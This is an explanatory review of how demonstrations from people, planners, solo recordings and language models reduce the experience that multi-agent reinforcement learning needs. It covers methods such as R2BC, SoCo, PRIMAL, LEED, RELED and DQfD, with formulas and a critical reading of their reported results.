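# Learning from Demonstrations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

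## Why multi-agent reinforcement learning needs so much experience, and what demonstrations add

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents together in one environment. They might be warehouse robots that fill orders, players in a card game, or cars that merge onto a motorway.

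Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021) write in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* that reinforcement learning usually requires millions of data samples from simulation, and they cite earlier reports that learning a complex multi-agent task from scratch can be impractical. Collecting the samples in the real world is rarely an option, because early policies are close to random and can be dangerous.

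One remedy is to give the agents a demonstrator to copy or consult. The demonstrator can be a person, a scripted program, a planner, an already trained agent or a language model. How much experience a demonstrator can save depends on why the agents need so much.

### The stochastic game

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each observation. Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. In this total, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

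The usual model for several agents is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. As Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer define it in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it has $n$ agents, a set of states, and an action set $A_i$ for each agent $i$. A transition function gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Each agent has its own reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$, which depends on every agent's action. In one environment step, all agents act at the same time, the state changes, and each agent receives its reward. Often an agent sees only part of the state, such as the area around a robot, and has to act on that partial observation.

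Games are classified by their reward functions. In a cooperative (or common-reward) game, all agents receive the same reward, as when every warehouse robot scores a point for any completed order. In a zero-sum game, the agents' rewards add up to zero, so with two players, one wins what the other loses. All other games are mixed, or general-sum. Driving is an example, because all drivers want to avoid collisions but each wants to arrive first.

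A cooperative team can rank its policies by the reward they earn. In other settings, how good a policy is depends on what the other agents do. The usual target is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. For any set of policies, the Nash gap is the most that any one agent could gain by such a change.

### Where the experience goes

Albrecht and colleagues use a toy task in which robots on a grid collect items, some too heavy for one robot. Each robot has six actions, so three robots have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. In general, $N$ agents with $k$ actions each have $k^N$ joint actions, as *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, and a learner that estimates a value for every joint action has to try them all. *V-Learning* (2021) calls this the "curse of multiagents". Most algorithms of the time needed a number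 of samples that grew at least in proportion to the number of joint actions, and so exponentially with the number of agents. Theorists have since found algorithms that avoid this exponential growth. According to *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024), the first appeared in 2021 but worked only for games with few enough states to list in a table.

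A simple way around the problem is to let each agent learn values only for its own actions and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Albrecht and colleagues compared this independent learning with a central learner that chose actions for both robots in a two-robot version of the grid task. Each independent learner had 6 actions to explore in each state, while the central learner had 36. Both approaches eventually found the best joint policy, which clears the grid in 13 steps, but the independent learners found it sooner.

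Independent learning has its own cost, however, because the other agents are learning too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the environment that a single agent faces. For agent 1 in a game of two it comes to

$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2) \, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $T$ is the transition function of the game, and $\pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2)$ is the probability that agent 2 takes action $a_2$ given its observation $o_2$. The probability of reaching $s'$ is an average over agent 2's possible actions, or, in a larger game, over all combinations of the other agents' actions. When agent 2 updates its policy, $P_1$ changes even though $T$ stays the same, so experience collected before the update reflects transition probabilities that no longer hold.

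The moving target can also lead the agents to a poor outcome. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each earn 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone earns nothing. Hunting hare earns 3 if the other hunter hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. Early in training, both hunters act more or less at random. Against a partner who picks each option half the time, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5, so both learn to prefer hare. As each hunts hare more often, the other's average earnings from stag fall further, so more experience of the same kind only reinforces the mistake.

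A shared reward also makes learning harder because it doesn't show which agents earned it. If three robots try to lift an item and two succeed while the third is too weak to make any difference, a reward of +1 for each makes the third robot's useless action look as good as the others. The third robot can learn that its action didn't help only by comparing many episodes in which it acted differently while its teammates did roughly the same thing, and its teammates rarely behave the same way for long.

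*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) derives conditions under which several agents need fewer samples than a single learner. The gain is largest when the task splits into independent parts, and it can become a loss as the parts depend more on one another. The number of agents matters less than how much each agent's success depends on what the others do at the same moment.

### A worked example

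In the extreme case, the team receives a reward only when all agents act correctly at once. Suppose each agent has 5 actions, one of them correct, and every agent must pick its correct action on each of 3 consecutive steps for the team to receive any reward.

If two agents act at random, their chance of success on one step is $1/25$. Their chance of succeeding on three steps in a row is $(1/25)^3$, or 1 in 15,625. With a third agent, it falls to 1 in 1,953,125. Each try takes three environment steps, so the team of two needs about 47,000 steps on average to get its first reward, and the team of three needs nearly 6 million. Until then, the agents have no reward to learn from.

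If a demonstrator supplies the actions of one of the two agents, only the other agent has to guess, and the team succeeds once in $5^3 = 125$ tries. In a team of three, the same help leaves two agents guessing, so the team succeeds once in 15,625 tries, as often as a team of two without a demonstrator.

A demonstrator can help even if it is often wrong, as long as its errors are random. If it picks the right action only half the time, the team of two still succeeds once in 1,000 tries, more than fifteen times as often as with no help. But if it always gets the second step wrong, the team cannot succeed while the agent follows the demonstrator.

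Real learners don't keep guessing uniformly, and they need more than one success to learn a task, but experiments with sparse rewards look much like this. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026) trained simulated teams on four cooperative tasks. In one task, Buzzwire, two agents attached to a ball must move it through a narrow corridor without touching the walls. MADDPG, a standard method that uses no demonstrations, did not reach the goal in any of five training runs. The same method made steady progress in Navigation, where the goal regions are large enough for agents to reach by chance. Demonstrations can help most in tasks like Buzzwire, where agents exploring at random don't find the goal.

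Successful demonstrations alone may not be enough for agents to learn a task. In the Balance task, three agents must lift a beam together, and an episode ends as soon as anything touches the floor. Zhang and colleagues tried one method that replayed stored demonstrations and another that penalised the agents for departing from them. After 6.75 million steps, the first method succeeded in none of its episodes and the second in about 1%.

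### Copying the demonstrator, with and without a reward

The most direct way to use demonstrations is pure imitation, in which the learner copies the demonstrator's actions without any reward signal. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the observation. Training this imitation policy requires no exploration, so the odds in the worked example do not apply to it.

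Its weakness is drift. A clone learns from the states that the demonstrator visited. Once it makes a small mistake, it may land in a state that no demonstration covered, where its next prediction is less reliable, and so on. The technical name is covariate shift. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the classical bound on the damage:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim R \cdot H \cdot L$$

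The left side is the reward that the clone $\hat{\pi}$ loses compared with the demonstrator $\pi^*$. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $R$ is the maximum total reward in an episode, and $L$ is the clone's error rate per step on states the demonstrator visits. The clone makes about $H \cdot L$ mistakes in an episode, and each could lose it the whole episode's reward. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R$ equals $H$ and the loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

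A team is more likely to make a mistake than a single agent because any of its members can make one. If a cloned policy errs on 1% of steps, a single agent completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. Three agents with independent errors all do so only 5% of the time. One agent's mistake can also lead its teammates into unfamiliar states.

Foster and colleagues proved that the quadratic growth from drift is avoidable. The clone's performance loss grows only linearly with episode length if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and if the clone uses one set of parameters throughout the episode and trains on the logarithmic loss (a penalty for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability). Their proof assumes that the clone's class of policies contains the demonstrator's policy. That is a strong assumption for a team, since a person who watches the whole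 screen may react to things that an individual agent cannot see.

By contrast, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can compound exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case, and that longer demonstrations do not help. The two results are compatible because a clone that chooses among a few actions can match the demonstrator exactly in most states, whereas a clone that outputs a steering angle is nearly always slightly off.

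One way to address drift is to keep the demonstrator available. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner acts and the demonstrator labels the states the learner reaches. In the analysis by Foster and colleagues, this helps when the learner can recover from a single bad action with little loss.

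Pure imitation can usually do no better than its demonstrator. Agents that also learn from reward can outperform the demonstrator because they can find out where it was wrong. On the Balance task, the demonstrator succeeded in 37% of its episodes and the imitation policy in 29%. Zhang and colleagues trained agents further with reward, while keeping the imitation policy available for suggestions, and these agents reached 42%. But on Transport, where three agents push a package to a goal, the same method beat the imitation policy and finished well short of the demonstrator. Unlike pure imitation, the method also requires a reward function.

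Demonstrations can enter this combined kind of learning in several ways. They can be used to pretrain the policy, or be added to the replay buffer, the store of past transitions that a learner samples for training. They can also shape the reward, so that agents receive some reward for behaving like the demonstrator. An advisor can suggest actions during training, and agents can use a learned value estimate to decide when to follow them. In competitive and mixed games, human data can also serve as the starting point for self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, or keep self-play close to human conventions.

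### Measuring the savings

Sample efficiency is how few environment steps a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure it with a learning curve, which plots the current policy's return against the number of steps taken so far. Albrecht and colleagues advise counting steps rather than episodes, because episodes vary in length and a method with longer ones would get more experience from the same number of episodes.

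Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list several measures that can be taken from such a curve, including initial performance, final performance and the time to reach a threshold. They recommend reporting more than one, because methods can rank differently on different measures. On Navigation, for example, the method of Zhang and colleagues passed the imitation policy after a median of 47,000 steps, compared with 122,000 for the method that replayed demonstrations, but the slower method finished with a marginally better return.

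The choice of threshold matters too. Zhang and colleagues use the imitation policy's return as the threshold, so worse demonstrations lower it. When they repeated Buzzwire with a human demonstrator, their method reached the threshold after 123,000 steps on average, almost as fast as the 117,000 it took with a scripted one, but the final return was clearly worse, at −87.7 against −68.9.

Such counts also leave out the work done before the first step. The human demonstrator on Buzzwire played 24 episodes, of which 13 reached the goal. This took a modest amount of a person's time, which is not counted on the axis. The demonstrator for Navigation was itself trained by reinforcement learning, with a more informative reward than the learners received, and the 47,000 steps do not include its training. Pretraining can also go uncounted. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning (Extended Abstract)*, by Subramanian,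 Taylor and colleagues, describes an experiment with the video game Pommerman in which one of the methods trained on many games between two rule-based programs before the 50,000 episodes used for the comparison.

Taylor and Stone ask whether earlier training of this kind should count against a method or be treated as a "sunk cost". If the source of demonstrations already exists, such as a script in daily use or an archive of human games, it is reasonable to ignore the effort that produced it. If somebody has to train or hire a demonstrator, the reduction in environment steps overstates the real saving, possibly by a lot.

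## Who can demonstrate for a team of agents, and what it costs

Demonstrating a task for a team of agents often requires hiring several demonstrators. The most informative recording is a joint demonstration, in which demonstrators control every agent at the same time. It shows what each agent should do while its teammates also act well. A learner can use it for ordinary single-agent imitation by treating the team as one agent whose action combines the actions of all its members.

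Such recordings are hard for people to make. Steering one robot takes most of a person's attention, so a team of three needs about three operators, who have to practise together before their teamwork is worth copying. A lone operator can switch from robot to robot, but then the others stand still. In *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025), a demonstrator controlled three robots at once with three analogue sticks on two game controllers. The demonstrator often steered only one or two of the robots, or laid the controllers flat and worked the sticks with both hands.

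Joint demonstrations also become less useful when the team changes. If a warehouse adds a fourth robot to a team of three, none of the old recordings show what the fourth should do or how the others should make room for it. A policy with one output per robot has no output for the fourth. Sharing a single policy among all robots helps, since the fourth can run a copy, but that policy was trained only on the traffic of a three-robot team.

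Researchers often take joint demonstrations from a trained team or a planner instead of from human operators. Mattson and colleagues point out that anyone who already has such a demonstrator may not need imitation. The other option is a single-agent demonstration, in which the demonstrator controls only one agent, with or without teammates present.

### One person, one robot at a time

Round-Robin Behaviour Cloning (R2BC) keeps the teammates present but lets them act for themselves. Each agent $i$ has its own policy $\pi_i$ and its own store of demonstrations $D_i$. Collection and training alternate:

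1. The environment resets and the person takes control of agent 1. The other agents run their current policies, which are untrained at the start.
2. At every step, the algorithm adds agent 1's observation and the person's action to $D_1$. It stores nothing for the other agents.
3. When the episode ends, the person moves on to agent 2, and so on through the team and back to agent 1.
4. At regular intervals, every agent refits its policy to its own store by behaviour cloning. These new policies drive the teammates in the next round.

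The refitting step minimises the squared difference between the policy's action and the person's:

$$L(\theta_i) = \sum_{(o_i, a_i) \in D_i} \lVert \pi_{\theta_i}(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

This procedure uses no reward. In the early rounds, the person drives one robot among teammates that still perform poorly, so the recordings show how to recover when a teammate gets in the way or fails to push. Recordings of near-perfect teams rarely include such situations.

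Mattson and colleagues tested the method on the same four simulated tasks that Zhang and colleagues later used: Navigation, Balance, Buzz Wire and Transport. The demonstrator here was a team policy they had trained by reinforcement learning. R2BC could use it for only one agent at a time, while joint behaviour cloning, the main comparison, recorded it controlling the whole team. The number of demonstrations varied with the difficulty of the task, and each result is an average over ten training runs. R2BC matched or beat joint cloning on all four tasks. It also did about as well as DAgger and DART, although both had access to the joint demonstrator. DART, another remedy for drift, adds noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the recordings include recoveries. The clumsy teammates in R2BC seem to serve the same purpose.

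However, part of the lead over joint cloning comes from splitting the policy among the agents rather than from who demonstrated. The joint clone was a single network that took in the whole team's state and produced every agent's actions. When the researchers kept the joint recordings but gave each agent its own network and observation, the score rose significantly on Balance and Transport and stayed about the same on the other two tasks.

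Using teammates that were learning also mattered. Variants in which teammates stood still or moved at random during collection gave unreliable results across the tasks, although random teammates did as well as R2BC on Balance.

The test with people used three small wheeled robots. In Navigation each robot had to reach its own goal, and in Block Pusher the three had to push a long block towards a target. The researchers themselves recorded two sets of 240 demonstrations for each task with joysticks in simulation, then ran the resulting policies on the robots without further training. If a demonstration lasted as long as a trial on the robots, a set took about six hours for Navigation and two for Block Pusher. The table gives R2BC's average reward over five starting layouts as a multiple of joint cloning's. In an intervention, a supervisor took over a stuck robot for three seconds.

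| Task | No intervention | One intervention | Two interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3.25 (p = 0.077) | 3.92 (p = 0.009) | 3.36 (p < 0.005) |
| Block Pusher | 5.9 (p = 0.013) | 5.84 (p = 0.011) | 3.16 (p = 0.024) |

The Navigation result without interventions is not statistically significant. The demonstrators also knew which method they were recording for, and the comparison was again between separate policies and a single central one. The large multiples are good evidence that one person with two controllers is a poor source of joint demonstrations, but they don't show how R2BC would compare with three skilled operators.

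R2BC also does not clearly reduce the total hours of human work. Suppose each of three agents needs 80 episodes. Three operators can record them together in 80 episodes, while one operator controlling each agent in turn needs 240, so the person-hours are the same. R2BC saves rehearsal, scheduling and extra equipment, but it requires the additional episodes and someone available between rounds of training. Agents that go on to learn from reward may need far less human data, as in Zhang and colleagues' Buzzwire test.

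### Recordings of an agent working alone

Some recordings already exist without any teammates in them, such as logs of a single drone on a search or a single robot doing housework. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Solo to Symphony*, developed a method called SoCo (Solo-to-Collaborative) to make use of them. (PegMARL, another method for single-agent recordings, turns them into extra reward instead.)

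A solo recording contains no cooperation, and a policy cloned from it has two difficulties in a team. The agent sees things that the solo agent never saw, such as several targets instead of one, and its body may respond differently when teammates push or pull on it.

SoCo starts by cloning one policy $\beta$ from the solo recordings. All agents share it, and it stays fixed from then on. During team training, a hand-written rule cuts each agent's observation into pieces that look like solo observations. In the Spread task, for example, agents have to cover separate landmarks. An agent that can see five landmarks gets five solo views with one landmark in each, and $\beta$ proposes an action for every view. A small network called the gating selector picks one of the proposals, $\tilde{a}$. A further network $\pi_\theta$, the action editor, then adds a correction based on the full observation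 $o$:

$$a = \mathrm{clip}\left(\tilde{a} + L \tanh\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o)}{L}\right)\right)$$

The constant $L$ limits the size of the correction, and the clipping function keeps the final action within its allowed range. The agents learn the selector and the editor from team reward with an ordinary multi-agent algorithm. Wang and colleagues tried two such algorithms, MATD3 and HATD3, on nine tasks with three training runs each.

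The clearest reduction in training steps came on LongSwimmer, where three agents control the joints of one swimming worm. HATD3 with SoCo reached a return of about 300 after roughly 1.0 million environment steps, nearly 40% fewer than the 1.6 million or so that HATD3 needed alone. Both ended at a similar level. On some harder tasks, SoCo also improved the final result. It beat both algorithms by more than 20% with five agents on Spread, and it beat HATD3 by 84% with three connected running robots. When two walking robots carried a package, the improvement was 92% over HATD3 but only 12% over MATD3, so the gain depends heavily on how well the underlying algorithm performs without SoCo.

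The values chosen for $L$ suggest how much the solo skill contributed. On all three Spread tasks $L$ was 0, which switches the editor off. Knowing how to reach a landmark was enough on these tasks once the agents had learned who should go where. On the other six tasks $L$ was between 1.9 and 3.15. Actions run from −1 to 1, so a correction of that size can reverse almost anything the solo policy proposes. With $L$ at 0 on the running task, the agents could not control the robots at all. Wang and colleagues also picked a separate $L$ for most combinations of task and algorithm, and finding good values takes extra training runs.

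The solo data in these experiments came from trained agents, not people. For each type of task, the researchers trained a solo agent until it stopped improving and then recorded a million steps of its behaviour. On LongSwimmer, that is more than the 600,000 steps that SoCo saved, even without counting the solo agent's training. The extra steps are easier to justify if one set of recordings serves several teams, as it did here for worms with three, four and five agents, or if the recordings had already been made for another purpose.

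### Copying a path planner

For some problems, software can produce joint demonstrations without a human operator. In multi-agent path finding, every agent must travel from its start to its goal on a grid, and no two agents may occupy the same cell or swap places. A centralised planner uses the whole map to compute a plan for all the agents.

*PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to train agents on such plans. In each training episode, the agents learned either from reward or from a demonstration, chosen at random with equal odds. For a demonstration, the planner ODrM* solved the map, and each agent learned to predict its own part of the plan from a 10 × 10 window around itself. The planner produced new plans as needed, so the agents did not depend on a fixed set of recordings.

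Without demonstrations, learning was much slower and ended with a worse policy. Varying the share of demonstration episodes between 10% and 50% made little difference. Training with teams of eight took about 20 days, after which any number of agents could run copies of the policy. In a large world without obstacles, teams of up to 1,024 agents nearly always succeeded, while the centralised planners struggled beyond about 100 agents. In a small world full of obstacles, ODrM* did better than the learned policy, handling up to 64 agents, while the learned policy began to fail with more than 8.

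One likely reason is that the planner has more information than the agents that copy it. Whether an agent should enter a corridor may depend on whether another agent, outside its field of view, is coming the other way. Two situations can then look identical to the agent even though the planner acts differently in them, and the agent cannot learn to tell them apart by copying more demonstrations. The guarantee by Foster and colleagues does not cover this case.

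The basic recipe is still in use. As *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) sets it out, researchers run a centralised solver such as LaCAM*, split each joint plan into one trajectory per agent, and pair every action $a_u$ of agent $u$ with what that agent could see, $o_u$. The policy then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o_u, a_u)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a_u \mid o_u)\right]$$

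After the split, each agent's trajectory still contains the cooperative behaviour but may not show the reason for it. For example, an agent may step aside for a teammate that it could not see. Many newer methods restore some of the lost information by letting neighbouring agents exchange it.

Learned path finding has improved a lot since 2018. MAPF-GPT cloned plans on a large scale with a network of 85 million parameters. HMAGAT combined large-scale cloning with local communication and planner-style collision handling. He, Duhan and colleagues (2026) call it the best learned method before their own, *PRIMAL3*. PRIMAL3 uses its demonstrator, the planner LaCAM3, more selectively than PRIMAL did. It measures the entropy of each agent's policy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. Early in a demonstration episode, the planner chooses actions for the agents whose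 entropy is high. Later in the episode, the planner's choices become targets for an imitation loss.

The system has coordinated 100,000 agents on a large random map. On random maps, its success rate is comparable to those of LaCAM3 itself and LNS2, another leading planner. On mazes, He and colleagues report that it outperforms other learned methods.

LaCAM3 is used only during training, but the trained system still relies on conventional planning. A standard shortest-path search gives each agent a reference route, and a rule-based procedure called PIBT settles conflicts between agents by priority, so the results can't be attributed to imitation alone. The reason to imitate a planner is that the learned policy can react to the current situation, whereas a precomputed plan may need substantial repairs as soon as one robot falls behind.

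### Language models as demonstrators

Many tasks have no planner as good as LaCAM3. A language model can attempt a plan for any task that can be described in words, so several groups have tried using one as the demonstrator. *LEED* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to route ten simulated cars through the street networks of Orlando and Hong Kong.

The prompt describes the task and lists the junctions, the roads between them, and each car's start, destination and departure time. GPT-3.5 replies with a route for each car, written as a sequence of waypoints. The cars drive these routes in a traffic simulator, which records trajectories of observations, actions and rewards. Every five training epochs, a new prompt adds the latest trajectories of the agents and the demonstrator, and GPT-3.5 revises the routes.

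Each agent then trains on a mixture of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \alpha \mathcal{L}^{a} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}^{e}, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(-\frac{k}{K} D\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^a$ is the loss on the agent's own trajectories, $\mathcal{L}^e$ is the loss on the demonstrations, $k$ is the current epoch and $K$ is the total number of epochs. $D$ is the distance between the agent's trajectory and the demonstrated one after stretching them in time to align them as closely as possible. Both losses come from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than a critic predicted. The demonstrations have their own critic, so an agent favours the demonstrated actions that turned out better than the demonstrations usually do, whereas behaviour cloning copies all of them.

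Duan and colleagues intend the agents to rely on demonstrations early and on their own experience later, but the printed formula does the opposite. At epoch 0, $\alpha$ is 1 and the demonstrations have no weight. Even at the smallest distance they report, about 41, the weight on the agent's own experience drops below 2% a tenth of the way through training. Elsewhere the paper calls $\alpha$ the expert weight, so the two losses may be swapped in the formula. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check this first.

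LEED reached a reward of just over 500 in Orlando after 100,000 steps, compared with about 400 for the best method without demonstrations. In Hong Kong it reached over 1,000, compared with 750 to 800. Ten rounds of feedback on GPT-3.5's plans raised the share of valid routes from 74% to 100% and the demonstrations' average reward from 478 to 503. The first plans already scored higher than the agents trained without demonstrations, so much of the gain came from having a decent route planner from the start.

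A follow-up, *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), introduces RELED, a method meant to make demonstrations that disturb the other learners less. When some agents suddenly start to imitate new plans, the environment changes for the others. RELED therefore splits the ten agents at random into two groups every ten epochs. One group follows the language model's instructions while the other runs its current policies, and then the groups swap roles. As in R2BC, the demonstrations show agents among teammates that are still learning.

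The feedback relies on a bound on how much the total return of the agents outside a group, $J_{-j}$, can change when the group $A_j$ switches from policies $\tilde{\pi}$ to $\hat{\pi}$:

$$J_{-j}(\hat{\pi}) - J_{-j}(\tilde{\pi}) \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \, \max_t |r_{-j,t}| \sum_{i \in A_j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\hat{\pi}_i \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}_i)$$

The term $\max_t |r_{-j,t}|$ is the largest absolute value of the outside agents' combined reward in any one step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the bound uses its maximum over all observations. RELED turns the two terms into warnings for the language model. The first warning lists instructions that coincided with unusually large losses for the other agents. The second lists, for each agent, the instruction behind the demonstrated action to which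 the agent's current policy gave the lowest probability. The model then rewrites those parts of the plan.

The bound is more useful as motivation for these warnings than as a guarantee. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the fraction in front is about 14,000. The proof also omits a square root from the inequality that introduces the KL divergence, so the printed bound can fail for very small policy changes.

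RELED still did well in the traffic simulator. After 500,000 steps, its agents reached a reward of 782 in Orlando and 1,493 in Hong Kong, compared with 482 and 865 for agents that learned independently with PPO. Travel times fell by 26% in Orlando and 58% in Hong Kong. Without the feedback, the reward was 20% lower in Orlando and 26% lower in Hong Kong. Demonstrations from randomised routes that favoured short paths were less effective. In Orlando, agents trained with them reached a reward of only 443, no better than with no demonstrations.

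Duan and colleagues also compared language models as demonstrators for RELED. After 50 rounds of feedback, plans from GPT-4 Turbo scored 753 on average and took 19.55 seconds to generate. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 685 and took 7.35 seconds, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 708 and took 6.86 seconds. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo. With one new set of plans every ten epochs, a full training run needs about 50 sets, which take roughly six minutes to generate. Testing the plans adds more overhead, because the two extra simulator runs per set would increase the number of environment steps by as much as a fifth. The reported total seems to leave out these extra steps.

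These models all came out between 2022 and 2024. Current models are far more capable planners, so the quality figures are probably too low for a system built today. The generation times won't apply either.

Using a newer language model may matter less than the tools the model can call, though. RELED gives the model ready-made functions, such as one that sends a car to a junction by the fastest route. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out complete routes itself, the share of plans that ran fell from 85% to 67%, and their reward fell from 685 to 429, below the 482 of agents trained without demonstrations. Much of the skill in these demonstrations came from conventional route finding, and the language model mostly decided how to apply it.

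A language model can also write the demonstrator as a program, which then runs without further calls to the model. In *LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote both a simple control policy and a reward function for robots that must spread out evenly inside a given shape. The control policy adds up three forces, which pull a robot into the shape, push it away from its neighbours and match its speed to theirs. During training, each robot maximises $Q - \alpha(a - a_{\text{prior}})^2$, where $Q$ is the critic's estimate, $a$ is the robot's action and $a_{\text{prior}}$ is the control policy's action, so the penalty grows as the two actions diverge.

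Zhu and colleagues report that the program improved sample efficiency by 185.9% on average. This figure is the number of training episodes needed without the program divided by the number needed with it. For the letter R, training took 1,360 episodes without the program and 720 with it. An average ratio of 1.859 means about 46% fewer episodes, which is still a good result for one piece of generated code. The resulting policies also worked on eight real robots.

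However, the code was often wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a correct policy and reward in 68.5% of 200 attempts. When it had no basic functions to build on, the rate fell to 2.5%. People have to prepare those functions and the prompt, and probably check the result.

There is little evidence that smaller language models can demonstrate well. In *Application of LLMs to Multi-Robot Path Planning and Task Allocation*, Kumar (2025) let Vicuna-7B choose actions whenever several copies of the critic disagreed. The agents did better with Vicuna's help than without it, but this was on a single simple task, and the model sometimes suggested actions that don't exist.

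### Comparing the sources

The effort behind different kinds of demonstrations is hard to compare because different people do the work at different times. Experts take a long time to write a planner, for instance, but anyone with a computer can then use it to produce demonstrations.

| Source | Human time | Computing cost | Quality | Cooperation in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator per agent | Every operator for every episode, plus practice | Low | Depends on how well the operators work together | Yes |
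| One person in turn (R2BC) | 240 episodes per task in the robot tests | Refitting between rounds | Good for the agent under control, poor for its teammates at first | Yes, with teammates that are still learning |
| Solo recordings (SoCo) | None if they already exist | Training a solo agent if they don't | High on the solo task, sometimes unusable in a team without correction | None |
| Path planner (PRIMAL, PRIMAL3) | None per demonstration | One planner run per demonstration | High, but based on information the agents lack | Yes |
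| Language-model plans (LEED, RELED) | Writing the prompt and functions | 7 to 20 seconds per set of ten plans, plus simulator runs | 67% to 100% usable after feedback | Little |
| Language-model code (LAMARL) | Writing the prompt and functions, checking the code | A few generations, then almost nothing | 68.5% correct | Simple rules for neighbours |

A good planner is among the best sources of demonstrations, but few problems outside path finding have one. A planner needs no human operators, can run indefinitely, and produces plans in which the agents actually coordinate.

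For other tasks, the choice depends mostly on how much of the difficulty comes from working together. In the traffic experiments, each car has its own destination and affects the others mainly by taking up road space. In RELED's tests, the ten agents share the streets with at least 90 other vehicles. A list of sensible individual routes helps a lot there, but it would help much less in Buzz Wire, where each agent's movement drags the other along.

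Some tasks can't be recorded solo. In the Transport task, for example, the package is too heavy for one agent to push. A researcher could make the package lighter, but the agent would then learn to push without waiting for help. R2BC matched joint cloning on Transport without this change, using a demonstrator that controlled only one agent at a time. For a tightly coupled task with no planner, it is the most promising of the sources that demand less of the demonstrator, although its inventors are the only people who have demonstrated for it so far.

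## Pretraining on stored demonstrations and replaying them

The two simplest ways to use stored demonstrations in reinforcement learning are to start training from a policy cloned from them and to put the recorded transitions in the replay buffer. Both methods work without further input from the demonstrator.

Cloning requires only observations and actions, but replay also requires rewards and next observations, which the learner uses to estimate each action's value. In the earlier worked example, one recorded success in the buffer would immediately provide the reward that two agents exploring at random need about 47,000 steps to find.

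### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, combined pretraining with replay in a method known as DQfD, which they tested on single-player Atari games. A DQfD agent has no separate policy network. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action and usually takes the highest, so imitation has to work through the values. The network minimises a sum of four terms:

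$$J = J_1 + \lambda_1 J_{10} + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{\text{reg}}$$

The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. $J_1$ is the squared temporal-difference error, the gap between an action's estimated value and a better-informed estimate made one step later:

$$J_1 = \left(r + \gamma Q'(s', a^{\max}) - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $a^{\max}$ is the action with the highest value in the next state $s'$ under the current network, and $Q'$ is an older copy of the network that keeps the target stable. $J_{10}$ does the same over ten steps, adding up ten recorded rewards before using an estimate, so a reward late in a demonstration affects the value estimates for earlier actions sooner.

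The imitation term is a large-margin loss:

$$J_E = \max_a \left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

The demonstrator's action is $a_E$, and the margin $l$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for all others. If the demonstrator's action has a value of 5.0 and the best alternative has a value of 4.5, the loss is 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the alternative's value drops to 4.2.

A demonstration shows one action in most states, so without the margin term, pretraining leaves the values of the other actions arbitrary. The temporal-difference target uses the highest value in the next state, which may well be one of these arbitrary values, and the error then spreads backwards through the estimates. The margin term keeps the values of untried actions below that of the demonstrated one. The temporal-difference terms keep the values consistent with the rewards, so that the agent can go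 on learning from its own experience. $J_{\text{reg}}$ penalises large network weights to limit overfitting to a small dataset.

DQfD makes 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone before the agent takes its first step. After that, when the buffer is full, new experience overwrites the agent's older experience, but the demonstrations stay permanently and get extra priority in sampling. The margin loss applies only to demonstrated transitions, since the agent would otherwise imitate its own mistakes.

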